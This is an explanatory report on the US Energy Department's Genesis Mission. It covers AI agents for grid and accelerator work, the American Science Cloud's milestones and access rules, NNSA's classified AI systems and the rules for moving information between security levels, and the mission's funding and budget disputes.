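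GRID-UNI, another early ModCon project, is developing AI agents for planning and operating the grid. The agents could practise on the Virtual Emulation Environment for Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems (VEE-ARIES), an AmSC partner at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. VEE-ARIES imitates real equipment, so an agent could respond to a simulated storm that disables ten power lines without putting any customers at risk.

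The emulator still needs accurate information about the real grid. Suppose two parallel lines carry 900 megawatts between them. Power divides in inverse proportion to the lines' reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. If line A has half the reactance of line B, A carries 600 megawatts and B carries 300. An emulator that wrongly gave them equal reactance would show 450 on each. If A's safe limit is 500 megawatts, an agent trained on that emulator would approve a plan that overloads the real line.

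DOE's February targets were to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times as fast and to improve electricity cost and reliability by "at least 10%". In its March slides for applicants, DOE changed the second target to "up to 10 percent". DOE gave no baseline in either version, such as how long it now takes to study a new power plant's connection to the grid. The slides also report no results from GRID-UNI.

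Smaller projects may get utility data more easily because they need fewer agreements. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists a project on optimising utilities in Alaska.

### Particle accelerators

DOE's laboratories already hold the data for the accelerator challenge, and AI tools are more widely used for it than in the other two cases. Accelerators and light sources make up half of the Office of Science's user facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *Supporting DOE's Genesis Mission*. Their control systems archive readings such as beam position, and operators record how they fixed faults.

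The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), led by Jean-Luc Vay of Berkeley Lab, brings together seven laboratories. Its main tool so far is an AI agent called Osprey. In a video for Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, an operator asks in plain language how beam positions in one part of the machine have varied together that day. Osprey identifies the relevant signals, retrieves the archived data, and writes and runs the analysis. Osprey began as one researcher's prototype and now runs at eight DOE accelerator facilities.

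Osprey speeds up tasks by a factor of 100, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Fermi MOAT Team Develops Particle Science With AI Models*. The baseline is probably an expert operator doing the same work, since Berkeley Lab's *Harnessing AI for Particle Accelerator Innovation* uses that baseline for the project's early results on finding and analysing data. Neither article reports how many tasks the team timed or how often Osprey's answers were correct.

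Faster analysis also shortens only part of a repair. Suppose a fault stops the beam for five hours, and staff spend 30 minutes of that time finding and plotting data. If Osprey cut those 30 minutes to 18 seconds, the beam would still be off for about four and a half hours. Advice on the repair itself could save more time. Fermilab expects MOAT's models to learn from documented fixes at all the accelerators and to cite the record behind each suggestion.

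Training a model on data from several accelerators requires identifying which signals mean the same thing. For example, one laboratory might record the current in a magnet, and another the strength of the magnet's field. Jefferson Lab leads a related project to create a common vocabulary for devices, signals, units and data quality, and will test it at two facilities first. Berkeley Lab's accelerator group is also helping to run accelerator workflows through AmSC's APIs.

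In the video, Osprey only reads and analyses data. Letting an agent change a magnet's settings is riskier, because a misdirected beam can damage equipment, so MOAT plans a digital twin of each accelerator complex on which operators can test changes first. DOE says SLAC, the lead laboratory for this challenge, is putting agents into accelerator control systems and connecting LCLS to supercomputers for the same purpose.

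### How teams get money and computing

The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the call for applications that opened on 17 March, offered $293.76 million in awards of two sizes. It covered the 17 challenges and four general topics: updating scientific software, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity, and fluid flow in energy equipment.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
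| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Team | At least two of: a laboratory or user facility, a company, a university or other non-profit | A larger team with at least one laboratory or user facility and one company |
| Purpose | Test whether AI improves a research process | Develop a promising approach |

Companies could together receive up to about 20% of a project's budget, and had to pay at least 20% of their own research costs.

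Phase I applicants filled in a spreadsheet with a tab called "Compute Resources". On 10 April, officials added computing availability to their selection factors, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). A good proposal could therefore be rejected if the computer it needed had no capacity left.

The call drew more applications than any previous DOE call, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) listed 278 winners on 22 July. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus. That is four times the top of the usual Phase II range, though the rules allow larger budgets. ModCon had supported Prometheus's early work on nuclear power. Idaho National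 Laboratory leads the project, which aims to halve reactor development times and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

DOE added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million in total, and six Phase I projects on 8 October. They include MOAT-Core, which will develop a shared AI system for running and designing accelerators, and a digital twin of SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' fusion machine. Another team plans to make the existing database of RNA structures five times as large before training models on it. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) put the total for the year at 297 projects. The projects in the two announcements add up to 296, and DOE did not explain the difference.

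Winning teams can use the platform's agent software, commercial AI models and DOE's supercomputers. GovCIO Media reported that the first round gave 342 organisations access to AmSC. DOE did not specify in July how much computing time or model use each team would receive. AmSC may adopt the teams' models and workflows if they succeed.

The nine-month schedule leaves little room for delays. A team that started as soon as DOE announced the awards was four months into its project when Lux opened in November. DOE planned to review each Phase I project after six months, which for such a team would be late January 2027, but it had set the deadline for these teams' Phase II applications at 17 December 2026. It said the date could change depending on when the awards began, since otherwise teams would have to apply before learning whether they were eligible.

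### The July 2026 list and data outside DOE

More than 15 agencies developed the expanded list of 33 challenges. For several of these, DOE has the computers but few of the data. The new civilian topics include chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer, veterans' health and the use of old data from space missions. For chronic disease, researchers would have to combine long-term health studies from the Department of Health and Human Services with the Environmental Protection Agency's data on chemicals. They would also have to protect patients' privacy, which is seldom an issue with DOE's own physics data.

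Veterans' health has the most developed arrangement. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has worked with DOE since 2016, nine years before AmSC began. According to the July 2026 list, Oak Ridge keeps copies of the VA's clinical records and of genetic data from its Million Veteran Program in a secure enclave with access to the Frontier supercomputer. The partners have published more than 50 papers and trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text. A long-standing agreement between the two agencies made it possible to copy the data to Oak Ridge.

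Copying the data may be harder for childhood cancer, because many hospitals and other organisations hold the records. About 15,000 American children are diagnosed each year, with hundreds of different diseases. If there were 300 diseases, all equally common, each would have only 50 new patients a year nationwide. The agencies propose federated learning, in which the model travels and the records stay put. In the standard method, each hospital *k* trains a copy of the model on its own *n<sub>k</sub>* patients and returns only the updated values, *w<sub>k</sub>*. A central computer then averages them,

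*w* = Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>* ÷ *N*) × *w<sub>k</sub>*,

where *N* is the total number of patients, and sends the result back for another round. This suits AmSC's principle of leaving data where they are. But hospitals must still record diagnoses in the same way, and the updated values can reveal something about individual patients, especially when a hospital has only a few.

### Are there too many challenges?

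The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, argued shortly before the first awards that even 26 challenges were too many. The president's order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which IFP said "had one goal, not 26". IFP wanted DOE to choose a handful of challenges with measurable outcomes, and to decide whether its priority was solving them or building a general platform for science. The two priorities require different work, and DOE might not have enough resources for both.

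IFP favoured problems where the government has a clear advantage, such as basic science and coordinating the electricity grid. It saw less need for public money in areas where companies already lead, such as many scientific AI models and, increasingly, automated laboratories. It also acknowledged a political drawback, because laboratories that lost out would have allies in Congress.

DOE does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism, and the mission has since grown to 33 challenges and 297 projects. The two-phase design partly addresses the criticism, because DOE can try many ideas cheaply and expects to give Phase II awards to only a small fraction of Phase I teams. However, this reduces the number of teams, not necessarily the number of problems.

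IFP's point about measurable outcomes is harder to answer. Of the 17 challenges open to applicants, DOE set numerical targets for both speed and cost only for nuclear energy and the grid. Without such targets, it will be hard to judge which of the others deserve more money.

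## The nuclear weapons challenges and classified data

Eight of the 26 challenges on DOE's first list concern American nuclear weapons or nuclear threats from others. Work on them requires data that do not belong in an open-science system, including records of weapons tests, production files and intelligence reports. NNSA is building separate computing systems for this work, although its laboratories share leaders, standards and some software with the open-science part of the Genesis Mission.

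### Seven challenges or eight

In June 2026, Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counted seven challenges that "focus on nuclear weapons and national security". DOE's funding call left out those seven, one on materials for "strategic deterrence", and one on buildings. The seven are grouped at the end of DOE's list, while the materials challenge appears in the middle. Eight is the better count because the materials challenge also serves the weapons programme and relies on NNSA's data and test facilities.

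Three of the eight deal with threats from others: nuclear emergencies, the spread of nuclear weapons, and forensics, which means tracing nuclear material to its source. The other five concern the making and upkeep of American weapons. In February the Department of Energy named these data for them:

| Challenge | Data | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Radiation detectors, environmental sensors, intelligence reports, simulations | Combine them into live estimates of risk |
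| Proliferation | Satellite images, sensor readings, open sources, government data | Find anomalies and prepare evidence for analysts |
| Forensics | Libraries of material signatures, test archives, laboratory measurements | Infer where a sample came from |
| Historical records | Over eight decades of classified tests and experiments, and unclassified research | Turn notes, drawings and photographs into searchable data |
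| Experiments | Live instrument readings, simulations | Schedule experiments and steer them as they run |
| Design and production | Past design and production records | Link designs and factories in a digital twin |
| Safety and production rules | Safety requirements, engineering and operating data | Draft safety analyses and work plans |
| Materials | Simulations, sensor readings, robotic experiments, decades of NNSA data | Choose, test and help approve materials |

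Some of the experimental data come from an X-ray facility at Los Alamos that films mock materials as they implode. Each frame is a radiograph, an X-ray image much like those from DOE's open facilities, but it belongs to the weapons programme.

The historical archive is the least ready for AI and the hardest to replace. Much of it exists only on paper or film, and DOE wants software to read the text, recover the shapes in old drawings and match them to test results. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so scientists cannot repeat a badly recorded test.

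The number of separate nuclear challenges fell to six in the July 2026 list. One broad challenge now covers experiments, design and production, and the archive and the safety rules no longer have their own entries. But the weapons work did not shrink. The broad challenge still calls for AI to use historical stockpile data, and a new joint challenge between DOE and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, aims to cut the time needed to develop conventional and nuclear weapon components "from years to months".

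### Whether the challenges use AmSC

No public document describes any of the eight challenges running on AmSC, and most of the evidence suggests that they run elsewhere. In Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), Monga described AmSC as limited to open science. DOE's descriptions of the eight refer to NNSA's own computers, archives and secure networks. Neither they nor the Scientific American article mentions AmSC.

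The nuclear weapons work is also funded separately. NNSA was not among the six DOE offices that issued the department's funding call. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the 2025 budget law gave NNSA $115 million, on top of the $150 million for civilian work.

Some AmSC documents mention national security. The American Science Cloud website invites companies to help develop technology for "national security workloads", and the project's official description, *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI*, promises secure enclaves for "sensitive or controlled work". But much sensitive information is unclassified, such as the export-controlled software that Lux may already run. An enclave for such software would not necessarily be secure enough for nuclear secrets.

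Parts of a security challenge could still run on AmSC. For example, a team might use public documents to train a model to read handwritten laboratory notes, and NNSA could then use the model on classified notes. No public source confirms that anyone has done this through AmSC.

The weapons laboratories take part in open projects, so a Genesis project at one of them is not necessarily a weapons project. The Department of Energy allowed all 17 national laboratories to apply for its research awards. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects on topics such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Livermore leads ten and takes part in 19 others.

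### What NNSA is building

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of the weapons and the production of nuclear material for them. This information is classified from the moment someone creates it, without an official having to classify it.

A week after the president's order, NNSA (2025) asked companies for ideas on developing AI for classified use, preparing data, improving models and working with industry, with answers due by 23 January 2026. The request's stated aims included faster development of nuclear weapons.

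On 30 June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, which will house the agency's first Genesis work. It was the first cloud authorised to process such data across NNSA's whole enterprise. The cloud is supposed to connect the laboratories that design weapons with the plants that make them, so that both can use the same engineering tools. DOE's design and production challenge seeks to speed up the handover from design to production. AmSC's lakehouse also runs on Amazon's cloud, but that does not mean the two systems are connected.

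NNSA already has El Capitan at Livermore for large simulations. NNSA (2026) announced plans in July for two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified research. HPE will build both with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Berkeley's Doudna will use the same family of chips, which should make it easier to move software between the open and classified systems.

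Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, said these systems would help cut discovery time "from months to minutes". Even going from one month to one hour would be a 720-fold speedup. A new supercomputer alone is unlikely to provide that. AI surrogates might, if they can replace slow simulations without losing too much accuracy, but new materials and parts will still need physical tests.

Users of a classified network cannot send secret prompts to an ordinary internet service, so companies can supply models only if a copy can run inside the network. In January 2025, ten months before the president's order, OpenAI and Los Alamos agreed to install the company's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Livermore and Sandia could also use the models.

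The fullest public plan for the software comes from Livermore. Bremer (2026), in *A National Security AI Platform*, listed the companies' contributions as model use, cloud credits, engineers' time, custom software and hardware. The plan has three stages, by fiscal year (which ends on 30 September):

- **2026:** a first working version, with workflows of hundreds of agents, a shared data store and a security review;
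- **2027:** agents that work for days, correct their own course and repeat cycles of simulation and experiment;
- **2028:** agents that run whole facilities and use the results to improve the platform.

The last stage of Bremer's plan includes doubling scientific productivity, which the mission as a whole promises only within a decade. The plan also looks unfinished, since one of its 2028 goals is "Expansion of scale [better define this]".

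The platform is probably the whole Genesis platform under another name, although its name suggests a separate system for NNSA. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) used nearly the same diagram with the label "American Science and Security Platform", and both talks showed the same leaders and five teams.

### How the open and classified sides connect

The clearest connection is through the people in charge. Brian Spears of Livermore is the technical director of the Genesis Mission, and Stevens, who directs ModCon, is his deputy. The infrastructure, data and models teams each have two leaders, one from a weapons laboratory and one from an Office of Science laboratory. The infrastructure leaders are Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia and Oral, AmSC's chief technology officer.

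Software also passes between the two sides. Los Alamos developed URSA and Livermore developed MADA, two of the agent frameworks that DOE recommends to open-science teams. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) promises "shared governance" and "common standards" for teams from DOE's offices and NNSA.

The data team plans to divide the platform into green, yellow and red "security fabrics". Grisham's slides do not define the colours, but they most likely correspond to the open, restricted and classified environments in DOE's infrastructure fact sheet. The same kinds of API and data description would work in all three, so an agent could search a green or red catalog with the same commands, but it would need separate permission for each.

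Common commands do not mean that data can move freely. DOE has not published detailed transfer rules for Genesis, but secure systems commonly follow a model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Give green the level 0, yellow 1 and red 2. A program working at level *p* may then

- read data at level *d* only if *d* ≤ *p*;
- write data to level *d* only if *d* ≥ *p*.

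A red program can therefore read a green dataset, but it cannot write its results to a green folder. Information can move only to a more restricted level unless an authorised reviewer clears it for release.

A trained model would normally take the highest level of anything it learned from:

*L*(model) = max(*L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, …, *L<sub>n</sub>*),

where each *L<sub>i</sub>* is the level of one of its *n* sources. An open-weight model from AmSC could move to the classified side after security checks. If NNSA then fine-tuned it on test records, the new version would be red, even if 99.9% of its training data were public.

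A model trained on classified data would be very difficult to declassify. A reviewer can read a 30-page report and remove the secret sentences, but a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is a 140-gigabyte file of numbers, and no one can identify which ones contain a secret. Testers could ask the model thousands of questions and still miss the one that makes it repeat a classified record.

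Weapons researchers can use nearly everything the open side produces, but open researchers get back only what reviewers release, mostly software and general methods. Models on the classified side may be older than those on AmSC's gateway, because staff must check each update and carry it in.

Some challenges need more than this one-way flow. DOE's descriptions of emergency response, proliferation, historical records, and design and production all call for data rules or tools that work across classification levels. In an emergency, for instance, a classified system might use intelligence to work out which streets to close. The local police would need the list immediately, without the intelligence behind it. Someone would have to decide beforehand what kind of answer the system may release, because a full review could take too long.

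### The mosaic problem

Even when every file is labeled correctly, facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined, a problem called "mosaic effects" in Grisham's list of challenges.

Suppose a museum keeps a valuable painting in one of 64 storerooms and wants to hide which one. The building has four floors, each with four corridors, A to D, and each corridor has four doors, numbered 1 to 4. Three ordinary documents are open to all staff:

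- a repair plan shows that the painting is on the third floor;
- a cleaning rota shows that it is in a corridor B;
- an order for a new lock shows that it is behind a door 2.

Each document leaves 16 possible rooms, and any two leave four. All three leave only one:

64 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1.

A reviewer who checked each document separately could reasonably release them all. Reviewers can't check every combination by hand, because a collection of 1,000 documents contains about 166 million sets of three. An AI agent that reads the whole collection could combine the clues by accident while answering an innocent question about repairs.

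US rules already let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together the facts reveal something new that needs protection. Recognising such a compilation in time is difficult. The museum's computer could record what each person and agent has read, and refuse the third document to anyone who has read the other two. But the refusal would itself be a clue, and three colleagues could still read one document each and compare notes.

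To recognise a dangerous combination of information, the software would have to know the secret it could reveal, so on the Genesis platform it would have to work at the classified level. It could read the logs of open systems, but its order to block a file would carry information from a classified system to an open one, which the usual rules forbid without a special arrangement.

DOE's plan for the historical archive could add to the problem because it covers unclassified research as well as secret tests. Old notes in a box have some protection because they are hard to find, and scanning and indexing them would remove that protection. Reviewers may therefore need to consider all the unclassified records together before DOE makes them searchable, even if earlier reviewers cleared every page.

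### Speed, dual use and oversight

DOE argues that nuclear work has become too slow for the threats the country faces. It wants to cut the time between detecting a nuclear threat and responding to it from days to hours, and to cut the time for planning and safety paperwork at weapons facilities by more than half. It also argues that old paper records could decay before anyone copies them.

NNSA's main public example so far is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that it developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) described "a sharply compressed timeline" from design to flight testing, and a lower cost. This is some evidence that combining these methods can speed up engineering, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. Aires Tide is also a proof of concept, and approving a weapon for the stockpile takes longer and has much stricter requirements.

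Herbert Lin, who studies security at Stanford University, saw the plans as the next step in a long history of computing for weapons. He told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers" and that no one in government was proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. The Genesis projects fall somewhere between making launch decisions and checking the grammar of a policy memo. Lin expected the old archives to contain interesting things that no one had found.

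Lin was more worried that people would treat AI as infallible, especially when they assess a possible attack. Even an accurate model needs care in the search for secret weapons programmes, because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose one in 10,000 shipments is illicit, and a model flags 99% of illicit shipments and 1% of innocent ones. Among 10,000 shipments, it would usually catch the illicit one but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

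Such a model could still save analysts a lot of time, because they would examine about 100 shipments instead of 10,000. It would be dangerous only if someone treated an alarm as proof. Mistakes would be more serious in forensics. DOE says fast attribution would show that misuse leads to "decisive American retribution", and a wrong attribution could direct that retribution at the wrong country.

Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, pointed out that the civilian challenges are closer to national security than they seem. Much of the science is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A particle accelerator can help show how particles behave inside a weapon, and faster biological research could produce knowledge that helps someone make a biological weapon. Sokhansanj suggested that DOE spend some of the Genesis money on countermeasures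 and cybersecurity.

This concern applies to AmSC even if it never holds a classified file. A dataset's colour rating depends on what it contains now, but the danger may come from what an agent can later work out from it. DOE's rules for open research would need to cover dangerous results as well as sensitive inputs.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a community group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, argued that even basic research there could strengthen the staff, models and computers that serve the weapons programme. It put weapons activities at about 89% of Livermore's requested budget for 2027. The one-way flow between open and classified systems supports the group's argument, but it does not show that any particular project has a hidden military purpose, and the group does not claim that it does.

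Tri-Valley CAREs' most concrete worry is safety. If an AI system left a hazard out of a summary or relied on an outdated record, workers might get the wrong protective equipment. Faster planning could also lead managers to schedule more experiments than the staff, equipment and waste systems can handle. The group wants clear rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks of its output, and someone to be accountable when its advice is wrong. It also wants DOE to disclose each project's funding, location and links to weapons work before the project goes ahead.

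DOE's plans already include human approval, tests by people who try to make the system fail, and logs of each search and decision. These would meet some of the group's demands inside the laboratories. But only people with clearances could read logs on a classified network, so DOE's inspectors might find the AI "auditable" while residents near Livermore learn very little about it. DOE could tell residents more by publishing unclassified summaries of errors and safety reviews, though it would have to check those summaries for mosaic effects as well.

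## What has been delivered, who can use it and who pays

AmSC had working services by the end of its first year, but in October 2026 only approved research teams could use its gateway to AI models, and several of its more ambitious features were still only planned. The project's initial $40 million was for twelve months. DOE intended to continue funding it from its ordinary science budget, but Congress had not yet settled that budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

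### The four milestones

In its January 2026 webinar, the American Science Cloud team set goals for the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth months. The dates below count from the project's start on 1 October 2025.

| Due | Goal | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Month 3, end of December 2025 | One login for several computing sites, and an API for finding data and running workflows | AmSC staff presented prototypes on 20 January, but the commands for controlling jobs were placeholders |
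| Month 6, end of March 2026 | Two or three research teams find data in the catalog, move them and fine-tune a model on Frontier, Perlmutter or Aurora | Teams carried out most of these steps in separate tests in April |
| Month 9, end of June 2026 | An AI agent finds data, trains a model and uses it across DOE and commercial machines | An agent trained a small model at one DOE centre in April |
| Month 12, 1 October 2026 | A minimum viable product that links the partners and commercial clouds | DOE demonstrated the wider Genesis platform in July; AmSC opened some services to selected users |

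The month 3 results met the part of the goal about finding data better than the part about using them. The catalog held real datasets, the login worked for two groups of accounts, and project leaders could see their allocations in a prototype "hub". The user dashboard was only a design mockup with dummy services behind it. For the API that controls jobs at each site, the team had finished the specification and written placeholder commands ("stubs"). The team also reported that an API for launching workflows existed, but that falls short of running a workflow at several sites.

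The April tests that Corley described are the best public evidence for month 6. Together they covered nearly every step, but none combined a catalog search, a transfer and fine-tuning on one of the three machines.

The closest match for month 9 is the coding agent that trained a small model on Polaris, but it did not have to find its own data or use a commercial cloud. On 29 October, the American Science Cloud (AmSC) listed agent workflows and data discovery on the gateway as "planned but not yet active". The listing shows only that users did not yet have these features, because AmSC's staff could have demonstrated such an agent before offering it to users.

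The team's goal for month 12 was a "pre-production environment", not a finished public service. In software, "pre-production" usually means a nearly complete system for testing. Even so, much of the work fell in the last few weeks. At the end of July, the American Science Cloud roadmap for the data catalog still had three features, including the new login, due between 31 August and 1 October. These are target dates and don't confirm that the features were delivered.

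DOE also used the term "minimum viable product" for the whole Genesis platform. Early in 2026, Gil told FedScoop that the department would unveil one later that year but had not yet chosen its format. The platform DOE demonstrated in July included AmSC, but the demonstration alone did not complete AmSC's list for October.

### The deadlines in the president's order

The executive order gave the energy secretary 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to send the White House at least 20 challenges, and gave the White House 30 more days to review them. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026), DOE published its 26 challenges in the week of 9 February, which was within the combined 90 days.

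A harder deadline required the secretary to seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one of the challenges by 21 August 2026, 270 days after the signing. DOE's July demonstration came about a month early. Two of the April tests also concerned subjects on the list of challenges, critical minerals and nuclear energy. How far DOE met the deadline depends on what counts as working. Software that sorts minerals data into tables is useful, but it is far from solving a minerals supply problem.

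The supercomputers took longer to arrive. In February, Gil said the mission would launch two "within months", AIP reported. Lux went live nine months later, and Equinox was still not running in late November.

### Who could use the services

In autumn 2026, the American Science Cloud (AmSC) was mainly for people who had already won Genesis money. On 10 September, it limited access to Phase I teams, which hold DOE's nine-month starter awards, and among those only to teams it had approved for the gateway. The gateway had the same restriction on 29 October. A project leader first had to fill in a questionnaire about the resources the team needed. If the team was awarded an "exploratory project" on the gateway, AmSC sent instructions for joining.

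These rules do not mention Phase II teams, such as the 12 that DOE chose in October, although those teams may have had other arrangements. The data catalog was open to what AmSC calls "early users" at least until the end of July.

GovCIO Media's figure of 342 organisations with access after the first awards therefore probably counts the members of winning teams rather than organisations that were using AmSC. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that DOE chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, which is at most about one in 18.

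Starting with a small group is sensible for a system still in testing, because AmSC has to pay for the commercial models its users call and help them when something breaks. But access this limited is far from the "Internet of Science" that Gil described to Zhang in November. Scientists outside the group can compete for time on Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter through the centres' usual programmes and download the laboratories' public data, but they don't have the common layer that AmSC adds.

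### What AmSC costs

In December 2025, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards for AI in science. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that $40 million of it went to AmSC, divided among four laboratories, and $30 million to Argonne for ModCon. Papka (2025), who leads Argonne's part of AmSC, put Argonne's share of the AmSC money at $4 million. Most of the other $250 million was for AI research in fields such as particle physics and materials.

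The $320 million came from the 2025 budget law and "other DOE appropriations", according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). It was not all new money for Genesis. Zhang noted that DOE had first invited applications for some of the awards in 2024, a year before the mission existed.

The $40 million also does not cover the computers and network that AmSC depends on. In fiscal 2026, Congress gave $513 million to the Argonne and Oak Ridge computing centres, $170 million to NERSC and $97 million to ESnet, according to the Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. AmSC's award was equal to about 5% of that $780 million total. AmSC can therefore offer large computers on a fairly small budget, but a cut to the centres would hurt it even if its own funding were safe.

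AmSC's cost from its second year on is harder to determine. DOE's 2027 request funds AmSC through the Office of Science's computing programme, but the programme's summary table has no separate line for it. The closest is Integrated Research Infrastructure, the older effort to connect the facilities, which DOE calls AmSC's core component. That line would grow from $3.1 million to only $5.8 million, so unless AmSC shrinks sharply, most of its money will have to come from the larger lines for research and computing centres. The computing programme's total budget would fall by $12 million.

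The 2025 budget law cannot easily fill the gap. DOE had until 30 September 2026 to commit the law's $150 million for science models and the cloud, but it can pay the resulting bills later, so some of AmSC's first award may still be funding work. DOE has been running on a stopgap law that extends 2026 funding levels until 11 December. Such laws extend the annual budget but do not renew one-time sums from other laws. For now, AmSC probably relies on money committed earlier and on what the Office of Science can spare from its regular computing budget.

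### The billions in the headlines

Much larger figures appear in announcements about Genesis. They describe different kinds of money, and some of them overlap.

| Source | Amount | What kind of money it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law | $150 million for DOE science, $115 million for NNSA | Appropriations, which Congress has made |
| December 2025 awards | More than $320 million | Awards paid partly from that law |
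| March 2026 call | $294 million | DOE awards to research teams |
| Agencies, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments, some for future years |
| Companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | A request that both chambers of Congress have rejected |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Up to $468 million | A proposed ceiling, not yet law |

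The $5 billion is the total that more than 15 agencies say they will spend on work related to the mission. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) itemizes part of it. The National Science Foundation counted $380 million for a network of 20 automated laboratories, more than $80 million for data systems and up to $100 million for AI-ready datasets. The Department of War expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, so over a quarter of the total was for a budget year that had not begun. These sums pay for the agencies' own projects, not for running AmSC.

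The $5 billion may not be additional money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that on the day Kratsios announced it, he also said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the total falls while AI spending rises, funding for other research must fall.

Nvidia and AMD account for $1.5 billion of the company contributions, at $1 billion and $500 million. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, listed the rest:

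- $200 million from OpenAI;
- $150 million each from Anthropic and Google;
- $100 million each from AMP and Emerald AI;
- $50 million each from Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron.

The companies made these pledges to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which serves all the agencies, so AmSC's share is not clear from the total. Credits are also less flexible than cash, because a laboratory can use them to run a model but not to pay someone to find the missing units in an old spreadsheet. Their stated value normally depends on the supplier's prices, so $1 billion of computing may cost Nvidia much less than that to provide. The $6 billion in Edwards's title includes the $2.4 billion, so adding the two would count the $2.4 billion twice.

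The White House proposed giving DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum $1.2 billion from the 2021 infrastructure law for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. According to the department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its total AI spending would have risen from $889 million to $1.97 billion. Without the supercomputer money, it would have fallen 13%, to $769 million. The largest cuts in AI spending would have been at NNSA and the office for critical minerals and energy innovation, while several smaller offices would have spent more.

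Both chambers rejected the request, and in November the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The ceiling would not guarantee DOE the full amount.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. Wright replied that the mission takes nothing from the Office of Science's programmes because its AI tools apply to every field (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). In November, Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026).

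Wright's argument does not settle the matter, because a tool can be useful to every field and still use up money that would otherwise have gone to an experiment. A better test is whether the Office of Science received enough new money to cover its new work. Its regular budget grew by about 0.1%, from $8.24 billion in 2025 to $8.25 billion in 2026, which was less than inflation. The 2025 budget law added some money for Genesis, but the office had to cover any cost beyond that from its own regular budget or with money from other DOE offices.

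The $294 million Genesis call in March was small compared with the Office of Science's annual budget but large compared with the funding scientists compete for. If the office had paid for the entire call, it would have used 3.6% of its budget, and the true share is lower because five other offices took part. Most of that budget keeps laboratories and instruments running or builds new ones, so scientists compete for a much smaller pool. The Genesis call was nearly three-quarters the size of the office's yearly open call for basic research, which offers up to $400 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026).

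This makes plausible the April warning in the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) that researchers applying to the Office of Science would face stiffer competition for grants. The open call in September shows that the ordinary route to grants still exists, but not how large it would have been without Genesis.

DOE is also considering how the mission should shape its later spending. According to *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), it asked the Office of Science's advisory committee how to prioritize the office's resources to speed up the use of AI, and requested a ten-year plan for achieving the Genesis Mission.

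The administration's preferences are clearest in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Programme | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | −1% |
| Fusion | 806 | 755 | −6% |
| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | −9% |
| Particle physics | 1,235 | 1,120 | −9% |
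| Materials, chemistry and X-ray sources | 2,528 | 2,146 | −15% |
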